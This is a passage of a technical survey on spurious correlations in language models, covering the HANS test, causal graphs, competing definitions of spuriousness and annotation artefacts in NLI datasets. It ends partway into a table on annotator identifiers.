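# Causal diagnosis of spurious correlations in language models under domain shift and adversarial attack

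## Spurious correlations and the causal terms used to describe them

In research on language models, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of a text (the cue) and the right answer (the label) that a model can use in training but should not rely on. Researchers also use the terms shortcuts, dataset bias and annotation artefacts, and they disagree about the precise definition. Causal diagnosis is the attempt to trace such an association to the process that produced the texts and their labels, and to work out from that process when a model that uses the cue will make errors.

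### The HANS test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A program can label this pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or by using the lexical-overlap heuristic, which answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The heuristic fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis.

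McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were learning this heuristic from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 training pairs. They found that the heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and the wrong answer for 261, so about nine in ten pairs with full overlap are labeled entailment. A model may learn little from the 261 exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. It could handle those with a separate rule about "not" and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

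The test they built, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs, and in every one the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The authors generated the pairs from templates. One template produces "The lawyer by the actor ran" as premise and "The actor ran" as hypothesis. Besides lexical overlap, HANS covers two narrower versions of the same heuristic:

- the subsequence heuristic, which accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise;
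- the constituent heuristic, which accepts any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. The nouns and verbs were chosen to combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not infer the answer from an absurd hypothesis, such as a book reading a student. Examples that depend on a verb taking a particular construction use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

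They then tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, which Google had pretrained on a large body of text. On HANS pairs where "entailment" is correct, all four scored between 93% and 100%. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on the other half of HANS, where guessing between the two answers would score 50%.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS non-entailment: overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
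|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

In the simplest case, where the subject and object swap places, BERT scored 0%. Human readers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors were not so lopsided. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, it scored 100% on all six parts of the test. BERT could therefore learn the distinction from suitable training data, but its learning was still patchy. In a variant of the experiment, the extra pairs included passive premises only where the answer was non-entailment. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned a new rule that passives mean non-entailment.

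These failures are much less common in the strongest models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on HANS without worked examples. On the non-entailment half, it scored 100% for overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80% for constituent, while LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a much smaller model, scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole, against 91% on MNLI. Small models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B IT scored 52.3%, close to chance, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). HANS has been public since 2019, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen the test in training. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found almost no trace of HANS in the training text of two Llama-style models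 they had built themselves, but this does not show whether GPT-4 saw it in training.

### The causal terms, with an invented example

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell whether a film review is positive or negative. Let X be the text of the review, Y its label, and Z the cue, which is the website the review names, either A or B. In the training data, most reviews that name site A are positive and most that name site B are negative. A classifier that is more likely to predict "positive" when a review names site A will do well on these data, although the name is not part of the reviewer's opinion.

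A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose devoted fans mostly post on site A and casual viewers on site B, and fans like more of what they see. The graph then has arrows from U, the kind of reviewer, to the site Z and the opinion Y. Z and Y each have an arrow to the text X, because both affect what the reviewer writes. The missing arrows matter most. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that drawing an arrow only allows for an effect, while leaving it out rules the effect out. There is no arrow from Z to Y here because posting on site A does not make anyone enjoy a film.

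*Confounding* is an association between two variables that arises because a third causes both. In the example, the kind of reviewer is the confounder because it influences both the choice of site and the verdict, which makes Z and Y correlated. Feder and colleagues describe a similar medical case. Hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and in how their doctors write, so a classifier trained on the pooled records gives weight to formatting.

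*Selection* can produce the same association without a confounder. Suppose fans and casual viewers use both sites equally, but site A hides its negative reviews and the company collects only visible reviews. Whether a review gets into the dataset depends on both its site and its verdict, and every review from site A in the dataset is positive.

A *collider* is a variable with arrows coming into it from two others. Entry into the dataset is a collider in the selection story, because Z and Y both affect it. A collider creates no association between its causes across all cases, but it does create one among cases where the collider has a certain value. A dataset is restricted in this way because it contains only the reviews that got in.

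An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Setting Z to A is written do(Z = A). In the film example, the company could toss a coin to assign each reviewer to site A or site B. This would remove the arrow from U to Z and leave the rest of the graph unchanged.

The difference between observing and intervening shows up in two probabilities. Go back to the confounding story, with no hidden reviews. Among reviews that happen to come from site A, the share of positive ones is

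P(Y = positive | Z = A) = Σ_u P(Y = positive | U = u) · P(U = u | Z = A).

This averages the verdicts of fans and casual viewers, weighted by how common each group is on site A. If the coin decides who posts there, the weights change:

P(Y = positive | do(Z = A)) = Σ_u P(Y = positive | U = u) · P(U = u).

Each group's weight is now its share of all reviewers. Fans are over-represented on site A, so the first probability is higher than the second. The second probability is the same for site B because the site doesn't affect the verdict. Without randomizing, an analyst can still compute the second sum from ordinary records if she has measured every confounder and each kind of reviewer appears on both sites. Feder and colleagues call these conditions conditional ignorability and positivity, and warn that data cannot confirm the first.

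The first probability is still the right one for predicting the verdict of the next review from site A, as long as the mix of reviewers on the site stays the same.

A *counterfactual* concerns a single case, such as how a particular review would have read if the same reviewer, with the same opinion of the film, had posted it on the other site. If X(A) and X(B) are the two versions, one can ask whether the classifier would give both the same label. Only one version exists, so researchers have to construct the other, usually by rewriting the text.

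### Domain shift and adversarial attack

The association between site and verdict can cause the classifier to fail in two ways. In a domain shift, the population changes. For example, many casual viewers might move to site A, changing P(U | Z = A). People's tastes stay the same and the word "dull" is as negative as before, but the name of site A is less strongly associated with praise. In an adversarial attack, an opponent chooses the change for each input. To make a hostile review pass as favourable, they might add the sentence "I also posted this on site A". A human reader still sees a hostile review, and the mix of reviewers on the two sites has not changed. The opponent can also try several additions and keep whichever one works.

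*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses one formula for robustness to both domain shift and adversarial attack. A model's robustness is its accuracy on a distribution D′ that differs from the distribution D of its training texts and labels. D′ may occur naturally or come from deliberate changes to the inputs. The formula does not show that attacks often change a text's label, though they are supposed to preserve it. Robustness to one kind of shift also does not guarantee robustness to the other. Wang and colleagues report that image-recognition models hardened against synthetic changes sometimes gained little or no robustness to natural ones, and that the question had received little study for language.

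By the distinction drawn here, HANS is closer to a constructed domain shift than to an adversarial attack, although it is often listed among adversarial tests. Its sentences were fixed in advance and not adapted to the answers of any one model.

### Why ordinary test data show neither failure

Classifiers are usually tested on a held-out part of the collected data. A spurious cue occurs with the label as often there as in the training part, so using the cue raises a model's measured accuracy. This test does not measure how the model performs after the population changes or under adversarial attack. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. In a small simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the association between a cue and the outcome reversed in a second environment, and the error of a model that used the cue rose about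 18-fold regardless of the number of training examples.

A held-out test on MNLI can barely detect a model's reliance on the overlap heuristic. The 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If such pairs are as rare in the held-out data, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random initial weights of the final classification layer and the random order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Although the runs' MNLI scores were too close to tell them apart, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023)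 describes them as falling into two groups, one that made use of syntax and one that treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of spurious correlations often conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether the data contain the correlation, whether the model relies on it, and whether that reliance causes errors when the model is used.

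Anyone who has access to the data and has thought of the cue can check for the correlation by counting. For MNLI and lexical overlap, the count is 2,158 against 261. All 100 BERT runs shared this training set, yet they behaved very differently on HANS. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to suspect that a model relies on it, but does not show that it does.

A model relies on a cue if its output changes when someone changes the cue and keeps the content that matters for the label. HANS does not test this directly, because every pair in it has full overlap. The correct answer varies while the cue stays fixed, and the model's answer hardly changes. When Min and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI, it answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. It also scored 84% on MNLI, which it could not have done by answering "entailment" every time, so something about the HANS pairs must prompt that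 answer. Overlap is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference. For the film-review classifier, the direct test would be to replace site A's name with site B's in the same review and see whether the predicted label changes.

Whether reliance on a spurious correlation causes errors in use depends on the texts the model is given there. HANS cannot be used to measure this, because half of its pairs were designed to make the heuristics fail, and sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced" are rare outside such tests. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) provides some evidence from a real application. It used NLI to check statements about what a text implies, and statements that shared the text's wording but made no sense sometimes received a high probability of entailment. The overlap heuristic would produce errors of this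 kind, but the paper presents them as examples and did not vary the overlap to test whether it was responsible. Reliance can also improve accuracy in use. The film-review classifier could rely on the name of site A for years and be more accurate for it, if the fans stay where they are and nobody tries to fool it.

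## Which correlations count as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause and neither variable affects the other. By this definition, the name of site A in the film-review example is spuriously correlated with praise, however long the correlation lasts. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word so strictly. They usually call a correlation spurious because they do not want a model to use it, for reasons that vary.

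### What researchers mean by the term

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveys these reasons. Bell and Wang searched a database of scientific papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They kept 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200, added 16 often-cited works, and developed a set of categories by reading all 65 closely. They found another 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, and these fitted the same categories. The final sample of 287 covers image recognition and general machine learning as well as language.

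Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used a causal definition. Four practical standards, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames, were far more common:

- generalizability (126 papers, 44%): a model should use correlations that hold in unseen data;
- relevance (104 papers, 36%): it should use correlations that are relevant to the task;
- harmfulness (80 papers, 28%): it should not use correlations that are socially or ethically harmful;
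- human-likeness (53 papers, 18%): it should use the correlations that a person doing the task would use.

A paper can use several of these frames at once, but the frames can also conflict. For example, minority groups receive a large share of online abuse, so the word "gay" correlates with toxic posts. This correlation may well hold in new data, but a filter that uses it will block harmless posts by and about gay people.

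Bell and Wang argue that each frame leaves a decision to the researcher. No correlation holds in every possible population, so a researcher who appeals to generalizability must list the populations that matter. Relevance depends on how someone has defined the task. Human-likeness, which they find in McCoy and colleagues' paper on HANS, requires an account of how people do the task, and developers often want systems that do it better than people. The survey's exact shares depend on how Bell and Wang read each paper and on their search terms, which would miss causal work that uses other vocabulary.

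### Competency problems

The broadest formal definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Let Z = 1 if a text contains a certain word. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, this fact alone should leave every label equally likely:

P(Y = y | Z = 1) = 1/k, for every word and every label y,

where k is the number of labels. A task that meets this condition is a *competency problem*. If a dataset for such a task departs from the condition, the correlation is spurious.

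The definition is most convincing for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, so the word "nobody" alone should not determine it. Yet *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that among the roughly 549,000 training pairs of SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference, another crowdsourced dataset), "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs.

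Gardner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "amazing" in film reviews. The word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by this word alone. They accept that reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, and that a system built only to classify reviews accurately can benefit from this correlation. They worry that such a system may classify reviews correctly without understanding how words combine.

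To show how annotators could produce these correlations, they use a simple model with two labels, 0 and 1. A person draws examples from a pool that meets the condition. Whenever an example contains the word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Half of the draws with the word have label 1, and the person keeps all of them. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps a share 1 − r. In the resulting dataset,

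P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.5, two thirds of the examples containing the word have label 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the bias easier to detect. More annotators help if their biases differ, but shared instructions can push them in the same direction. Gardner and colleagues intend the model to approximate the outcome of human bias, and do not claim that annotators work this way.

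They detect artefacts with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The counts for "nobody" give a z of about 68. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, they used a strict threshold of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 100,000 times needs only 34.1%.

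The test therefore picks out common words with slight imbalances. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label. To see whether a model learns such imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that other researchers had trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues caution that a model may treat a word differently within a sentence.

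The definition is weak where a single feature really does settle the answer. Gardner and colleagues also tested the task of deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "They had a cup of tea", for example, "of tea" belongs to "cup", not "had". Phrases with "of" almost never attach to the verb "have", so this combination strongly predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues say that this correlation is not an artefact, although it violates their condition.

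Researchers still look for artefacts by measuring how well words predict labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs by how strongly they are associated with each label and treats the top-ranked pairs as spurious.

### The limits of balancing a dataset

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing the data until no word correlates with a label, the obvious remedy if all such correlations are spurious, would remove either too little or too much. In their example of a four-text training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorize the pairs without learning what the words mean, and it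 will then label "not very good" positive because the text contains "very good".

Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would require adding texts in which "very good" is negative and "not good" is positive, so the pairs would no longer carry any information about sentiment. Balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep enough useful ones.

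Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable. When a text leaves out relevant facts, readers rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data that balanced them away would have no defaults to rely on. Schwartz and Stanovsky do want models to unlearn social stereotypes, however. For other correlations, they prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. A sentiment classifier they tested labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not show whether the writer was pleased.

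Serrano and colleagues tried balancing in practice by weighting each training example so that thousands of words would be less predictive of the label. In SNLI they did this for 3,866 words, and the average deviation from balance fell from 0.057 to 0.040. In a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, it fell from 0.154 to 0.047. The method failed on MNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with.

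Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and question-pair data were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another. For SNLI, the probability of seeing such a gap by chance was below 10⁻²² before reweighting and below 10⁻¹³ after. These figures show that a bias remained but do not measure its size. One possible cause is that reweighting made pairs of adjacent words more predictive. Among 200 randomly chosen pairs in SNLI, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that the unusual examples may be of lower quality, or too few and too similar for a model to learn much from them even when they are given more weight.

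### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlations between words and labels do not all have the same status. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentence positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. It is also easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than a group who use "amazing" as a complaint.

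Eisenstein distinguishes two properties. Y(Z = z) is the label a text would have if someone set the cue to z and left the rest of the text unchanged.

- The cue is *uninformative* if P(Y | Z = z) is the same for every z. This is a slightly more general version of Gardner and colleagues' condition.
- The label is *invariant* to the cue if Y(Z = z) = Y(Z = z′) for every text and every pair of values z and z′.

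Counting is enough to check the first property, but the second depends on what would happen under an intervention, so checking it requires assumptions about what causes the label.

Eisenstein's example is a small grammar that produces sentences with a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective. An annotator reads each sentence and labels its sentiment, which depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. The subject is pizza or sushi, and the grammar chooses it together with the sentiment:

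| Subject | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The parameter α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the word "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment. If the annotator always recognizes the intended sentiment, P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2, so with α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, so the word helps predict the label without affecting it. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a model that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of positive sentiment would do badly.

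The reverse can happen with negation. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences written without it ("was delicious") and 1 − β₊ the share written with it ("wasn't disappointing"). Let β₋ be the share of negative sentences without negation ("was disappointing"), the others being of the type "wasn't delicious". Then

P(positive | positive adjective) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋).

If both shares are 0.9, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time. Negation on its own is uninformative because it is equally common in praise and complaint. If both shares are 0.5, the adjective is uninformative too, because half of the sentences that contain "delicious" deny that the food was delicious. Adding or removing the negation would still reverse the label of every sentence, so the label depends on negation even though negation on its own does not predict it.

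So neither property implies the other. Words also become informative without annotator bias, because people do not negate half of what they write. Eisenstein recommends focusing on cues like "pizza", which are informative even though the label is invariant to them. He argues that word and topic frequencies are more likely than word meanings to change between domains. This is a general argument about language, and his example does not test it.

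Using the invariance definition requires knowledge of the task. Nobody can write a complete causal model of a language, but a partial one may be enough to justify claiming, for example, that actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review. The direction of causation may also be unclear. Eisenstein assumes that the text causes the annotator's label, whereas in the earlier film-review example the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Finally, neither property distinguishes "not" from "delicious", although researchers became interested in spurious correlations partly because negation predicted contradiction in NLI.

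### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, address the problem of negation with two probabilities. Let W be the rest of the text. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is

PN = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, W = w, Y = y).

This applies to a text that contains the feature z and has the label y. It is the probability that the label would change if a different word that fits the context replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is

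PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, W = w, Y ≠ y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding a feature to a text that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. This probability depends on the context, so Joshi and colleagues average it over contexts. They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS.

Suppose the premise is that a difference grows over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the hypothesis would not contradict the premise, so PN is high. Adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction, so PS is low. For a director's name in a film review, both are low. Joshi and colleagues call features like the name *irrelevant* and features like "not" *necessary*. Both are spurious by their definition, but even an ideal reader has to use the necessary ones. Irrelevant features correlate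 with the label only through confounding. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call this case purely spurious in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and relabeling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, and they did not estimate PS, which their definition of spuriousness depends on. They concede that almost every feature is spurious, strictly speaking, because context can override almost any of them. In practice they would exempt features with a high PS, but they set no threshold. Negation in NLI is a mixed case. Part of its correlation with the label comes from confounding, because crowdworkers also tend to write contradictions by negating the premise.

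Other researchers define spurious correlations differently. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how models represent concepts internally, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. By that definition, "not" in the example above would not be spurious. *UNMASK* (2026) lists lexical overlap among the spurious features of MNLI and reports that it shifts the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. By Joshi and colleagues' reasoning, this shift is not necessarily a fault, because changing the overlapping words often changes the correct answer too. Bell and Wang quote Joshi and colleagues as an example of the relevance frame, but Joshi and colleagues' main point is that many features called spurious are relevant.

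### Which methods work for which kind

Joshi and colleagues then used RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, to compare an irrelevant feature with a necessary one. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of a hypothesis. They edited MNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended this way, and 90% of those were labeled neutral. The necessary feature was lexical overlap.

In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance varied little between examples with and without "!!". But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially those labeled entailment. Low-overlap pairs may require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. Each model saw only one group, so the experiment does not show that balancing is useless when both are available.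 Joshi and colleagues think balancing often helps with necessary features, because it gives more weight to rare combinations such as double negation.

They also tried to erase each feature from the model's internal representation with iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to detect the feature. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing most of the information about overlap took about 300 rounds, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply. Information about overlap was apparently necessary for classifying these pairs correctly.

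A third experiment scored how easily a classifier could recover the feature after training on balanced data, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Discarding examples to balance the labels reduced the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but left the score for overlap almost unchanged, at 3.6 compared with 3.5. Another debiasing technique left the score for "!!" at 48.5, so the reduction depended on the method.

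Irrelevant and necessary features also require different tests. Changing a feature and expecting the same prediction is fair only if the feature is irrelevant. If the feature is necessary, the researcher has to vary the context instead, as HANS does, which may introduce other difficulties. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS but 93.6% on non-entailed pairs with high overlap from MNLI, so some of its errors on HANS may come from sentence structures that are rare in MNLI rather than from the overlap heuristic.

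### The definitions applied to two features

Suppose annotators label film reviews by reading them. In the training data, most reviews that name site A are positive because of who posts there, and most reviews that contain "not" are negative. The table applies each definition to both features.

| Definition | Name of site A | "Not" |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics: correlated without a causal effect | Spurious | Not spurious, because it affects the label |
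| Gardner and colleagues: any single word that predicts the label | Spurious | Spurious |
| Schwartz and Stanovsky: any word or combination that can mislead a model | Spurious | Spurious, as is "not good" |
| Eisenstein: informative, but the label is invariant to it | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Joshi and colleagues: low probability of sufficiency | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious but necessary |
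| *Probing the Probes*: predictive but not causally necessary | Spurious | Not spurious where removing it changes the label |
| Generalizability | Spurious if the mix of reviewers will change | Spurious if the use of negation will change |
| Relevance | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Human-likeness | Spurious if readers ignore the site | Not spurious if the model reads it in context, as people do |
| Harmfulness | Spurious if the errors fall on a disadvantaged group that uses the site | Spurious if the errors fall on speakers of a dialect that uses double negatives |

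## How the making of a dataset ties a cue to the label

Judging whether a label is invariant to a cue requires assumptions about what causes the label. For a text dataset, many of these assumptions can come from a description of how people collected the data.

### Drawing the graph

Four questions supply most of the arrows:

- Who wrote the text, and what influenced them? Each influence gets an arrow into X.
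- Who assigned the label, and what did they look at? A reviewer who rates a film reports her own opinion. An annotator who reads the review later bases the label on the text.
- Which came first, the text or the label? A later event cannot cause an earlier one.
- What did the collectors leave out? If their filter depended on both the cue and the label, the graph needs a node for entry into the dataset, with arrows from both.

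For the third question, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives the rule of thumb that whichever of X and Y existed first is typically the cause, provided that whoever produced the other worked from it. If both came from a common source, their order in time does not make one the cause of the other.

A single node for the text is often too coarse. Veitch and colleagues split the text X into a part that the cue does not affect, a part that has no causal connection with the label, and a part connected with both the cue and the label. In the film-review example, the verdict on the acting belongs to the first part and the name of the site to the second. Drawing the graph does not require sorting the words of every review into these parts.

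### Common causes and filters

Suppose the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review receives, and the cue is the review's sentiment. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, books get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books are also quicker to mark a review as helpful, so the type of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes. Sentiment may also affect the votes through the text, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which of these associations a model may use.

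Their example of selection is a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 horror films and 1,000 romantic comedies, and 200 of each are excellent, so genre and quality are unrelated. Only 150 of the horror films reach 100 reviews, and all of them are excellent. Among the romantic comedies, 90% of the excellent films and 90% of the rest reach 100 reviews. In the dataset, every horror film is therefore excellent, compared with 20% of the romantic comedies.

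A researcher cannot distinguish a common cause from a filter using only counts of Y and Z. If the product type is the only source of the association, the association disappears when only book reviews are counted. Likewise, in the hospital example from Feder and colleagues, a hospital's typical wording may be useless for predicting the diagnosis within any one hospital. To confirm a filter, a researcher needs the cases it removed, such as the films with fewer than 100 reviews, but collectors often don't keep them.

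### Text written to fit a label

In the two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, the association comes from the annotation procedure, which *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes. A crowd worker saw a premise, such as an image caption, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. The worker therefore had the label before writing the hypothesis. In the graph, the premise, the label and the writer each have an arrow into the hypothesis. The premise and the label have no arrow between them, because every premise received all three labels.

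If the writers' choice of words did not depend on the label, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which would score 34% to 35% on the SNLI and MNLI test sets. Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MNLI test sets.

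To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word w and label y,

PMI(w, y) = log [ P(w, y) / (P(w) · P(y)) ],

after adding 100 to the counts so that rare words would not dominate. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. A convenient way to denial is to insert one of these words. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses the same four words to divide a training set of 206,175 MNLI pairs, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the counts:

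| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 (76%) | 1,521 (10%) | 1,992 (14%) |
| Without | 57,498 (30%) | 67,376 (35%) | 66,630 (35%) |

The association is strong, but only 7% of the pairs contain one of the words. A rule that labels those pairs "contradiction" and the rest "entailment" would be right 38% of the time. Most of the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy must therefore come from other clues.

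Gururangan and colleagues found that writers of entailed hypotheses often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Writers of neutral hypotheses added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and the trend is similar in MNLI. Writers may have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, which would help to explain the overlap heuristic that HANS tests.

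Some of the annotators' habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more generally that annotators' biases start in the instructions dataset creators write. This effect is hard to detect within one dataset because all the annotators read the same instructions.

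Datasets by other writers help show whether the cues come from the writing procedure or from the crowd workers. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, studied a dataset that physicians wrote from clinical notes. Contradictions there also tended to negate the premise or to assert that the patient was in good health. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate. These figures are not comparable with the 67% for SNLI, which came from a much weaker classifier. Still, the cues persisted with both physicians and language models, so the inexperience of crowd workers is not the whole explanation. A more direct test would keep the same writers and change their instructions.

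Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full NLI model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. But hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, and 72.7% is far above chance. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a later version of Proebsting's study, cites evidence that NLI models still use the premise even when they could do well without it, and leaves open how much the artefacts harm robustness.

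Deleting the easy examples is not a reliable remedy, because this filtering can create new correlations. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a clue to those labels.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a procedure that filters hypotheses written to a target label. Workers received a context and a label, and kept writing hypotheses until a model misclassified one or they ran out of tries. Which hypotheses succeeded depended on the cues the model already relied on. If the model associated negation with contradiction, successful hypotheses containing negation would tend to have one of the other labels.

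### Models that learn the annotator

Individual writers have habits too. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They gave BERT an identifier for the person who wrote each example.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without identifier (%) | With identifier (%) |
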